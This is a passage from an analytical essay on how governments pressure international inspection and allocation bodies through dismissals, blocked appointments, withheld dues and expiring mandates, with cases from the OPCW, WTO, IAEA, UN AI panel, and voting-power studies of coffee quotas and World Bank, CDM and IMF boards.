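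The judges set aside Bustani's dismissal and awarded him his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and Pfirter had held it for almost a year. The OPCW had to pay, so the governments that voted to dismiss him bore the cost only through their contributions to its budget. The judgment gave later directors-general a legal argument against dismissal, but it came too late to protect Bustani's tenure.

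### The empty Appellate Body

The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's highest court, the Appellate Body, by blocking appointments, without dismissing anyone. The court had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal against the ruling of a WTO dispute panel. *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (2017), by former member Hillman, notes that they served four-year terms, renewable once. Each appointment needed a consensus of the WTO's members, so a single country could block it. *The Uniqueness of WTO Court Elections as Compared to other Multilateral Courts* (2020) identifies the Appellate Body as the only international court whose elections depend on consensus.

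In 2016 the United States used this rule to refuse a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, objecting to rulings he had taken part in. It then blocked all new appointments. One of its reasons was that members kept working on cases after their terms had expired. *Shaffer, Elsig and Pollack on the Appellate Body Reappointment Crisis* (2017) responds that the court's working procedures had provided for this since 1996.

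As terms ran out, the number of members fell below the three needed to hear a case. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) dates the loss of guaranteed binding review to 11 December 2019. All seven seats are now empty. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the case, so the ruling stays in limbo. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said the appeal "goes into the void" in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

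In February 2026, the United States itself appealed a ruling on some of its tax credits to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it keeps non-functional by blocking appointments. It blocked them for the 95th time that month (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*), and the count had reached 102 by 24 November. At a meeting that day, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the latest proposal to fill the seats (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

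The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never agreed to. It told the WTO in October that it had found 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) adds that limits on the court protect Americans from rules that Congress has not approved. A WTO ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This is a real problem, because a government that thinks the court has exceeded its powers has almost no ordinary remedy.

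Blocking appointments is still a poor method. It lets the United States close the court to every member without having to persuade the others, who cannot be sure what would make it stop blocking. In April the United States questioned whether a reformed system was possible.

Other members have limited the damage through an interim arrangement, set up by a group of them in 2020, under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a release from March 2026, reports 61 participating members and two completed appeals. It also reports 22 new disputes in two years and five panel rulings that members adopted without an appeal. The system still settles cases, but a country outside the arrangement can avoid a binding result.

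The consensus rule also affects who leads the WTO. According to the Third World Network, the United States dropped its opposition to Okonjo-Iweala only after Joe Biden won the presidential election in November 2020.

### What the remedies cost

Single terms are among the best-supported safeguards. The European Court of Human Rights has one judge from each member state, who also sits on cases involving that state. A reform in 2010 ended reappointment, which made it possible to separate the effect of wanting another term from the effect of the government's original choice of judge. Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, found that the change significantly reduced judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them. Inspectors and members of allocation boards do different work, but they face the same temptation to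 favour a government if they need its support to stay in their posts.

Non-renewable terms deprive governments of a way to reward good work. Hermansen and Naurin (2022) studied the Court of Justice of the European Union, where terms are renewable, and found that renewal encourages judges to perform well and lets governments hold them to account. A newer version of this research, *Shaping the Bench*, found that governments consider both a judge's ideology and influence when deciding on reappointment. Governments can therefore also use reappointment decisions to remove judges they find inconvenient.

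Single terms also tend to be long, usually nine years in international courts, so a bad choice does more harm. Even when judges can't be reappointed, governments can reward loyal ones with other posts later, as Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*. A ban on government jobs for some years afterwards would help, though it might put off good candidates.

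A single-term limit would not have protected Bustani, who was already in his last term. He needed a rule allowing removal only for cause. The convention would list the grounds, and an independent panel would decide whether the evidence met them. Such a rule makes it harder to dismiss someone who is merely bad at the job. The US complaints were largely about management, whereas the tribunal's example of a possible justification was grave misconduct. A treaty could add serious and persistent neglect of duty to the grounds, and allow suspension with pay during a short inquiry. A drawback of the Narcotics Control Board's rule is that colleagues may protect one another.

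Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a temporary majority of governments from replacing a whole board at once. They also keep some experienced members in office. But they create frequent vacancies, and under a consensus rule any one government can block the appointments to fill them. The United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body this way, by blocking new appointments as members' terms ended.

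Outside bodies can also make some of the nominations, as the World Health Organization does for three seats on the Narcotics Control Board. This brings in candidates whom no government has sponsored, but it moves some of the lobbying to the nominating body, which may also answer to governments.

Caretaker rules reduce the benefit of leaving a post empty. The ITU's *Convention* requires its council of member states to fill a vacancy for secretary-general or deputy at its ordinary session if that falls within 90 days, and otherwise at a special session. The temporary appointee can later stand for election. Another option is to let incumbents stay until their successors arrive. That keeps the body working, but it gives a government that likes the incumbent a reason to block a successor, and gives the incumbent a reason to please that government. It also invites the objection the United States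 raised at the WTO, that people without a current mandate are making binding decisions. A caretaker rule in the founding treaty would be harder to attack than one in a court's own working procedures.

Letting a large majority make appointments when consensus fails does more to address a blockade than any of these measures. A powerful state may then have to accept someone it opposed, and it may respond by refusing to cooperate or pay. For an audit body, that is usually better than having no inspectors, because a state that refuses an inspection at least does so openly.

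### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments and companies have large stakes in this subject. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Anyone could apply through an open call, and the Secretary-General then recommended a list to the Assembly, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer, and UN employees could not serve.

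More than 2,600 people were candidates. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them independently. The nationality limit prevented any country from dominating the list. The International Institute for Sustainable Development lists two nominations each for Germany and the United States.

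The General Assembly appointed all forty members of the AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Under the WTO's consensus rule, that objection alone would have blocked all the appointments.

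Ukraine objected to one candidate, the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that this expert had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose this candidate without opposing the other thirty-nine.

The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are weaker than the opium board's. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it sets no test for which interests should exclude a candidate. It also does not bar people who depend directly on a government. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says members come from government, academia, companies, civil society and international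 organisations. If Ukraine's description is accurate, the early form of the 1925 rule might well have kept the Russian nominee out.

Disclosure may be enough for a panel that writes summaries and is not allowed to prescribe policy. It would give little protection to a body that allocated computing power or inspected data centres, where a single decision could be worth a great deal to a member's government or employer. The resolution also lacks a recusal rule like the ITU's and a procedure for removing members. All forty terms end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution does not specify whether members may serve again or who would continue the work if the Assembly had not agreed on successors by then.

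## Control through budgets and expiring mandates

A government that can't replace an inspector may still be able to withhold funding or let the inspector's authority expire. It can do either without changing a rule or convincing other members that the work is bad. One large contributor can cause a cash shortage by paying late, and a temporary mandate ends unless enough governments vote to renew it.

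### Dues, donations and arrears

An assessed contribution is a payment that each member state must make, set by an agreed scale that usually reflects national income. The council decides how the organisation spends it. An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment for a purpose the donor chooses. It lets staff do more, but the donor can stop giving without breaking any rule.

Graham (2015) argues in *Money and Multilateralism* that earmarking lets individual donors bypass members' collective decisions by making their own deals with a secretariat. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, found that earmarked money made projects less cost-effective and less successful at the World Bank and five other development organisations, and attributed this to the extra reporting that donors demand.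 Those organisations finance development and do not inspect anyone. At an audit body, the greater danger is that donors will fund examinations of their rivals but not of themselves.

States face mild penalties for arrears, which are dues not paid on time. Under the IAEA's two-year rule, a government can stay a year behind and keep voting. The World Trade Organization acts sooner, barring members from chairing its bodies or receiving its documents after a year without payment. The United States was in that position in March 2025, according to International Business Times' *US 'In Arrears' At The WTO*. It could still block appointments to the Appellate Body.

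Governments can also constrain a body while paying everything they owe, by refusing to let its budget grow. Zero real growth lets the budget rise only with prices, while zero nominal growth fixes it in euros or dollars, so inflation reduces its real value every year. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article, traces both policies to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest Western contributors that began pressing for zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s.

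### What the IAEA can afford to check

The IAEA's regular budget, which comes almost entirely from assessed contributions, is €442.1 million for 2026, the same as in 2025. The secretariat had proposed zero real growth, but member states agreed on zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the resulting cut at 3.8 percent a year, or €51 million over the two years. If costs rise as the Agency's formula assumes, the 2027 budget will buy about 7 percent less than the 2025 budget did.

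Of the regular budget, €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification. The Agency lists another €40.2 million of verification work for 2026 as "unfunded", which means that it needs voluntary money. That is 19 percent of the planned running costs, and it is very unevenly spread:

| Verification work, 2026 | Regular budget, € million | Unfunded, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements | 63.6 | 0 |
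| Inspections in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Instruments such as cameras and seals | 25.0 | 8.7 |
| Analysis of information about states' nuclear activities | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Computer systems for safeguards | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| All verification, including items not listed here | 171.4 | 40.2 |

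The Agency puts its legal obligations first and uses dues to pay for all inspections in states that have placed their whole nuclear programme under safeguards, so no donor can stop those inspections by withdrawing a grant. But the usefulness of an inspection depends on equipment and analysis, and about a quarter of the planned spending on instruments and on information analysis depends on donors. A shortage of donations may therefore reduce what inspectors learn without reducing the number of inspections.

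The IAEA also relies more on voluntary money where the politics are harder. Nearly half the planned cost of inspecting the nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspections by choice, is unfunded. So is two-thirds of the cost of monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal, which limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Board of Governors authorised that monitoring in August 2015 "subject to the availability of funds". By February 2025 the IAEA had pledges to cover the work only until the end of that year.

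The Group of 77 (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that voluntary contributions made up 34.7 percent of the agency's total revenue in 2025, and warned that relying on them too heavily could harm its independence. Voluntary contributions are also unstable. They fell by 5.1 percent in 2025, after cash donations fell by 11.4 percent in 2024, according to the IAEA's accounts.

Few members defend the frozen budget on its merits. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) calls repeated zero nominal growth a cut in real terms that the Agency cannot sustain without harm to its programmes, but accepts the 2027 budget "in the spirit of consensus". A freeze also lets members avoid arguing about what a larger budget should pay for. The European Union expects safeguards to need more money because the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing. The Group of 77 wants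 a balance between inspection and the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology, from which its members benefit more directly.

### When the money doesn't arrive

Members can leave a body short of cash by paying late, even after its budget is approved. Members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million in dues when they reviewed the 2025 accounts, an amount that the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* called unprecedented. In June 2026 the Agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the dues, were both late.

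Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports that the UN collected a smaller share of its dues in 2025 than in any of the previous six years and started 2026 with no cash reserves. The General Assembly had just approved a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than the year before. In July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN had no cash beyond August.

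A UN rule made the organisation's cash shortage worse by requiring it to return any unspent part of its approved budget to member states, even when it had underspent because their dues never arrived. The General Assembly suspended the rule at the end of June, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

In September, payments of $725 million from the United States and $641.4 million from China kept the UN running. By October, unpaid dues to the regular budget had fallen to $1.46 billion, from $1.87 billion a year earlier. By then 141 governments had paid in full, but India's delegate said that a single member, which he did not name, owed more than 90 percent of the arrears (quoted in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026)).

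In November 2025, OPCW members adopted a two-year budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025). A year later, about €20 million, a quarter of the annual budget, had not arrived, so the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told every division to pause operations from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*). The United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution by October, according to an outside expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If that is right, the United States owed about two-thirds of the missing money.

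The pause affected deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Other governments had donated money for some of this work, but such donations are of little use when the organisation can't pay for the staff and services behind a mission. The United States probably did not mean to stop the work in Syria, since it has fallen behind on payments to several international bodies at once, but the effect on the inspections was the same as if it had.

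### Two investigations that Russia ended

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a single permanent member can end any investigation that the Council must regularly renew.

The OPCW's fact-finding team in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The Council gave the investigators a one-year mandate and renewed it for another year in November 2016. The investigators attributed some attacks to Islamic State and others to the Syrian government, Russia's ally.

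On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a further one-year renewal of the investigators' mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia said that the Council should wait for the investigators' next report, which was due within days. That report held the Syrian government responsible for releasing the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, an attack that killed dozens of people. Russia vetoed a second attempt at renewal on 16 November, again with eleven votes in favour. The next day Russia also vetoed a Japanese proposal, supported by twelve members, to keep the investigators in place for 30 days while talks continued, and the mandate expired.

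Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on evidence collected by others. These were fair questions about method, and the Council could have made better procedures a condition of renewal. Russia proposed changes in a rival text, but only four members voted for it. Closing the investigation left nobody to apply better procedures to the next attack.

The second case concerned the panel of experts that the Security Council set up in 2009 to monitor how well states were applying its sanctions on North Korea. The Council renewed the panel's mandate roughly once a year. The panel's March 2024 report covered suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Russia would have broken the sanctions by accepting them. On 28 March Russia vetoed the next renewal, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed on 30 April.

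Russia had said it would accept renewal of the panel if the Council agreed to review the sanctions themselves every year. The sanctions have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia could veto the panel's continuation because its mandate was due to expire. The sanctions therefore remain in force without the UN experts who reported on violations. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but that rule does not cover decisions on sanctions.

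### The replacement for the North Korea panel

In October 2024 eleven states announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the UN. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

The team published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. The team stated that North Korea had supplied Russia with up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. The team estimated that North Korea stole about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

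These reports are detailed, and Russia cannot vote to stop the next one. But the team lacks much of what made the panel useful. The Security Council had urged all UN members to cooperate with the panel, which could write to any government on the UN's behalf and ask it to explain a suspicious shipment. The new team has no such standing with governments outside the group, including China and Russia, whose territory and banks matter most to enforcing the sanctions.

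The panel also included experts from China and Russia, so its findings were hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. All eleven participants in the new team are allies or close partners of the United States, and they supply much of the evidence. North Korea and Russia reject the team as illegitimate. Its findings may well be correct, but a government that doubts them has no neutral body to ask. The members also choose the topics, so the team is unlikely to examine a member's breaches as readily as it examined Russia's.

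The Syrian investigation had a better successor. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against, but it has no veto at the OPCW. The new team kept the OPCW's access to samples and laboratories, and its authority came from a treaty that almost every country has joined. Even so, its first report did not appear until April 2020, more than two years after the earlier mandate lapsed.

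### An expiry date in dispute

An expiry date can put a mandate in dispute even without a veto. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, was due to end on 18 October 2025. Shortly before that, Britain, France and Germany invoked its "snapback" clause, which restores earlier UN sanctions if Iran fails to keep its commitments. The United States (*U.S. Statement*, 2025) treated the earlier resolutions as back in force and asked the IAEA Board for a clear new mandate on verification and reporting. The Russian Federation (2026), speaking also for China and Iran, told the Board that snapback had no legal effect, that resolution 2231 had ended, and that the topic no longer belonged on the agenda.

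The IAEA's ordinary inspections in Iran rest on Iran's safeguards agreement, which lasts as long as Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and member states' dues cover their €10.5 million cost. But permanent authority did not guarantee access. Inspectors had to leave after the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by September 2026 they had resumed inspections only at the Bushehr power plant, according to The Korea Times.

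### Ways to keep a body running

Multi-year budgets stop governments from using annual budget negotiations to punish an unwelcome finding, and they let staff plan long investigations. But they protect only the decision to spend, not the supply of cash. Both the IAEA and the OPCW had two-year budgets when they ran short of cash in 2026.

Reserves address late payment directly, though most are too small. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. That would cover a month's spending, or less than a third of the dues outstanding from 2025. The OPCW had an €8 million reserve and used all of it. The UN would need a reserve of 22 percent of its budget to survive a year without its largest contributor. Governments may be reluctant to provide one, partly because those that pay on time would be insuring the organisation against late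 payment by others.

Levies on the regulated activity can fund international bodies without going through national treasuries. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills collect contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. In Iraq, 0.8 percent of the oil revenue from the Oil-for-Food Programme paid for UN weapons inspectors, so they did not need annual grants from the governments that disagreed about their work. The IAEA uses this method very little. It expects to recover only €1.5 million in 2026 from states that have agreed to reimburse some safeguards costs.

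Revenue from a levy falls when the activity being levied shrinks, which gives the auditor an interest in keeping that activity going. A levy also does not protect auditors if the managers they investigate control the money, as in the Oil-for-Food Programme. The levy should go directly to the audit body, at a rate fixed in the founding treaty.

The most effective protection for a mandate is to reverse the default, so that the body continues until its council votes to end it. Under that rule, Russia would have needed nine votes to close either investigation, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the closure. But the same rule might have prevented the investigations from starting. Russia voted for the Syrian mechanism in 2015 knowing that it could end the mechanism later, and might well have vetoed an open-ended one.

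A treaty could instead extend a mandate automatically for one more year if the council fails to agree, which would give investigators time to finish open cases. It could also name a successor in advance and require the outgoing staff to hand over their files and evidence. That would have shortened the gap in Syria, and states would agree to it more easily before they knew which government the findings would embarrass.

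### The case for making bodies ask again

Permanent money and open-ended mandates remove a legitimate check. A body that never has to justify its budget may become wasteful, keep working on a problem that no longer exists, or ignore fair criticism. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general and a candidate for UN secretary-general, said in August 2026 that he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold money from a UN whose direction it disliked, though he added that dues were still an obligation (TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*). Oil-for-Food supports the point, since donor governments did not pay for the program and it received weak scrutiny.

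The objection is stronger against unlimited mandates than against reliable payment. Members can review a body's performance every few years, with an outside evaluation, and vote together to cut its next budget or close it. A government that withholds dues on its own makes that decision for everyone else, without having to give a reason or show that the work was poor. At the OPCW in 2026, the missing payments halted both efficient and wasteful work.

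A reasonable compromise would fix the budget for several years, delay any cut until the next budget period, and require a large majority to end the mandate early. Governments could still punish poor performance, but they could not stop an inspection already under way. These rules would not force a powerful state to pay. If the largest contributor refuses for long enough, the other members must either pay its share or accept a smaller body.

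## How a council seat affects who gets the resource

Council members have a reason to vote themselves a larger share of whatever a body allocates, but they can do so only if their votes or their presence in the room change the result. When only some members sit on the council, researchers can compare countries on it with those off it. When every member has a seat, as at the tuna commission ICCAT, they can compare members with strong votes to those with weak ones.

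### Votes and voting power

A state's voting power is how often its vote decides the outcome, which can differ a lot from its share of the votes. For example, a council might have four states, A, B, C and D, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and require 7 of the 10 votes for any decision. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each state's power in such a council. Their method assumes that the states declare their support one at a time, and that the state whose votes first bring the total to 7 or more decides the outcome. The four states can declare their support in 24 orders, and a state's Shapley-Shubik share is the fraction of those orders in which it decides.

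| First to vote | The six orders, with the deciding state in bold | A decides | B decides | C decides | D decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A**B**CD, A**B**DC, AC**B**D, AC**D**B, AD**B**C, AD**C**B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | B**A**CD, B**A**DC, BC**A**D, BCD**A**, BD**A**C, BDC**A** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | CA**B**D, CA**D**B, CB**A**D, CBD**A**, CD**A**B, CDB**A** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | DA**B**C, DA**C**B, DB**A**C, DBC**A**, DC**A**B, DCB**A** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
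| Total | 24 orders | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

State A has 40 percent of the votes but 14/24, or 58 percent, of the power. It also has a veto, because the other three states together have only 6 of the 7 votes needed to win. B has 25 percent of the power. C and D have 8 percent each, even though C has twice as many votes as D, because A can win only with B or with both C and D.

A formula gives the same shares without a list of orders. A state's share is the sum of (t−1)!(n−t)!/n! over every winning coalition that would lose without it, where t is the number of states in the coalition and n is the number on the council. B is essential to AB, ABC and ABD, which each add 2/24, so its share is 6/24.

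A member's power depends on the voting threshold as well as its number of votes. If 6 votes were enough to pass a decision, A would cast the deciding vote in only 10 of the 24 orders and would lose its veto, while C would have as much power as B. The higher threshold therefore helps the largest member here, although councils often require large majorities to protect their smaller members.

Power also depends on who gets a seat on the council. In *Governing Global Commons*, Bräuninger and König (2000) studied the four-chamber council of the international authority that regulates deep-sea mining. They found that states in special-interest groups, such as major exporters of the minerals concerned, were more likely than most developing countries to win a seat and a veto over majority decisions.

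### Coffee quotas

The International Coffee Agreement limited its members' total coffee exports in most years from 1963 to 1989 and divided that total among them. The shares were valuable. In *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, Igami (2015) estimates that the agreement raised prices 75 percent above the competitive level and moved about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. An estimate for only 1982 and 1983 puts the price increase at 30 percent.

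The *International Coffee Agreement 1976* (Tractatenblad, 1976) gave exporting members 1,000 votes as a group and importing members another 1,000. Each member received up to five basic votes, and most of the other votes depended on how much coffee the member had recently sold or bought. No member could hold more than 400 votes. Decisions on quotas needed two-thirds of the votes cast by each group, so an exporter with 400 votes could have blocked any quota.

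The treaty dealt with this through repeated votes. If three or fewer members on one side had blocked a proposal, the council could vote again within 48 hours. If two or fewer blocked it the second time, a third vote could follow within 24 hours. If only one exporter or one importer blocked it at the third vote, the proposal passed. Two large exporters could still block it together. In the four-state example, this rule would let B, C and D outvote A and cut A's power from 14/24 to 8/24, the same as B's.

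The quotas followed a formula. When coffee prices fell to a set level, the council fixed a total for the year. At least 70 percent went to exporters in proportion to their past exports, and the rest in proportion to their verified stocks. The smallest exporters had separate amounts that grew each year. The formula limited bargaining but also favoured countries that were already large exporters. A country with a big quota could export more, which brought it more votes and therefore more say over the next quotas.

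Coggins (1993) writes in *Rationalizing the International Coffee Agreement Virtually* that a handful of the larger members drafted the annual quotas before the full council voted. He attributes the agreement's 1989 collapse largely to small exporters' anger about their shares.

In *On the operations of the International Coffee Agreement*, Bates and Lien (1985) related each exporter's 1982 quota to its Shapley-Shubik power, using simultaneous equations and assuming that votes took a year to adjust. In a working paper, *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement* (1984), they used the voting rules to predict which allocations members would accept. They checked whether the proposals that passed fell inside the predicted range and those that failed fell outside it.

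Voting power is hard to separate from export size in this case. The countries with the most votes were also the biggest exporters, and the treaty required the council to reward past exports regardless of votes. Bates and Lien acknowledge that the power index treats all coalitions as equally likely, although governments often vote in blocs. They also declined to report other versions of their model, arguing that theirs translated the agreement's rules directly. Coggins could account for the 1984/85 quotas with a bargaining model that did not try to imitate the vote. So even if quotas closely match voting power, the votes may not have caused them.

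### Loans from the World Bank

The World Bank allows a different comparison because most of its members have no national on the board at any given time. *The Corporate Governance of the World Bank Group* (Lombardi, 2008) describes a board of 24 executive directors. The United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France appointed one each, and groups of countries chose the rest.

In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Kaja and Werker (2010) compared lending to developing countries on and off the World Bank's board. Countries on the board could expect more than twice as much from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the Bank's main lender to middle-income countries. They estimated the average bonus at $60 million and found that it was larger when loans were in high demand, as one would expect if board members were getting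 ahead in a queue.

They found no such bonus at the International Development Association (IDA), which gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. The same directors run both lenders, so the difference can't come from who sits on the board. Before 1989, countries on IDA's board did receive more than comparable countries. That advantage disappeared as IDA lending came to depend more on the Bank's staff ratings of each country's policies, and there is no sign that board members received better ratings. The Cold War ended at about the same time, so the ratings may not fully explain the change. Still, it suggests that an allocation formula can make a seat less valuable, as long as council members can't influence the scores that go into it.

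### Carbon credits

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries meet part of their climate targets with credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Its Executive Board had ten members and ten alternates, who usually came from national bureaucracies. The board registered projects and approved methodologies, the rules for calculating how much each type of project cuts emissions. A project deserved credits only if it would not have gone ahead without them. A wind farm that cost €100 million to build could earn credits worth €6 million a year, so investors had good reason to seek help from a government on the board.

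In *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects* (2009), Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa analysed decisions on 985 projects and 239 methodologies up to October 2007. They used probit regressions to estimate how each factor changed the probability of approval, controlling for technical quality. They measured the quality of methodologies by the first recommendation of the board's expert panel. Expert advice on projects was confidential, so one of the researchers, who served on the team that gave it, graded every project himself.

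| Decision | Factor | Change in probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | The country hosting the project had a seat | +22.6 percentage points |
| Methodology | An international organisation, usually the World Bank, developed it | +32.8 percentage points |
| Project | The country buying the credits had a seat | +5.4 percentage points |
| Project | The same, after controlling for project size and the countries' emissions and investment | +0.9 percentage points |

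A board seat could do less to help projects than methodologies, because the board approved 94 percent of projects and 45 percent of methodologies. The larger estimate, for methodologies, is also less certain. Seats for the host country and the buyer country tended to occur together, and neither effect was statistically significant when Flues and colleagues included both in the methodology model.

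The quality of a methodology affected the board's decisions more than board seats did. The board departed from the expert panel's final recommendation on a methodology in only 3 of 218 cases, and the effect of a seat disappears when that recommendation is used to measure quality. However, governments may have influenced the experts between their first and final recommendations, so that the board had no need to overrule them. A board member chaired the panel, and independent panel members often complained about this connection. The panel's final recommendations were also related to most of the political factors in the study, while its first ones were not.

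### Could something else explain the advantage?

Flues and colleagues found that countries did not do significantly better in the years just before they joined the carbon-credit board or after they left it. This makes it less likely that countries with seats would have done well anyway. Large countries may win seats more easily and also submit better proposals, but their size and technical skill would have helped them before and after membership too. The result also counts against the idea that members simply learn how to write a good application, since they would keep that knowledge after leaving. The test can't exclude small effects.

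Need is harder to rule out because it changes from year to year. A government that expects a crisis may try to get a seat shortly before it asks for a loan. In *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, Luongo (2025) studied two groups of African countries that have little chance to do this because they rotate their International Monetary Fund (IMF) board seats in an order set long in advance. Fast-growing countries with weak state institutions were still somewhat more likely to get a turn, but Luongo controlled for both factors.

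Using data from 1980 to 2019, Luongo found that countries on the IMF's board had about four more loan conditions a year than countries off it. These conditions are policy changes that the IMF requires of a borrower. Luongo argues that governments wanted many of them, because they could then blame the IMF for unpopular reforms. In support, he found larger increases in conditions that weakened trade unions or eased hardship, and no significant increase in conditions requiring the spending cuts and market reforms that the United States favours.

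That reading is plausible, but a board seat might also expose a small country to more pressure. The results concern the terms of loans, not their size, so they make it more likely that a seat has a real effect but can't confirm that it doubles the money a country receives.

### Influence without votes

Voting power explains little of the advantage of holding a seat. Each member of the carbon-credit board had one vote, but the board held only two formal votes in its first seven years. It made its other decisions by consensus, after discussions in which alternates also took part. In *Corporate Misgovernance at the World Bank*, an earlier version of their study, Kaja and Werker attribute the advantage to "soft forces like boardroom culture". Luongo found an effect of similar size whether a country's national was the director or the alternate. The two African groups held 3.0 and 1.6 percent of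 the IMF's votes in 2024, far too few to approve or block a loan.

Luongo's data suggest that directors exert most of their influence before the board votes. Executive directors took part in 10 of 19 loan negotiations when the African borrower had a seat on the board, but in only 34 of 196 when it did not. African directors also spoke for nearly twice as long when the board was discussing their own country. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who represented a group of countries on the board, wrote in his memoirs that he could give the job his full attention only after Tanzania had secured its loan. The board almost always approves the programmes that reach it, so a director who wants to change one has to act earlier. A rule that kept members out of the final vote on their own country's loan would leave most of this influence in place.

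Conversely, a large share of the votes does not guarantee success. By 1981 the United States, the World Bank's largest shareholder, had voted against 112 loans because of the borrowers' human rights records, but the board rejected none of them. Governments still fight over votes. According to Vestergaard and Wade, attempts since 2008 to reform the Bank's shareholdings have left China, India and Indonesia underrepresented for the size of their economies. A fairer distribution might make the Bank more legitimate, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to change lending much.

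Powerful outsiders can also influence decisions without a seat. The World Bank had no seat on the carbon-credit board, yet its methodologies had a bigger advantage than those of countries with seats. Malik and Stone found that well-connected multinational companies lobby the World Bank to release money it has withheld from poorly performing projects, and that this works partly because the United States and Japan have so much informal influence there. Several studies reviewed by Flues and colleagues found that developing countries receive more money from the World Bank and the IMF while they sit on the UN Security Council. Researchers usually explain this as a reward from major powers for their Security Council votes. Even if a lending body completely reformed its own council, bargains made in another body could still affect its lending.

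### Resources that governments could misuse

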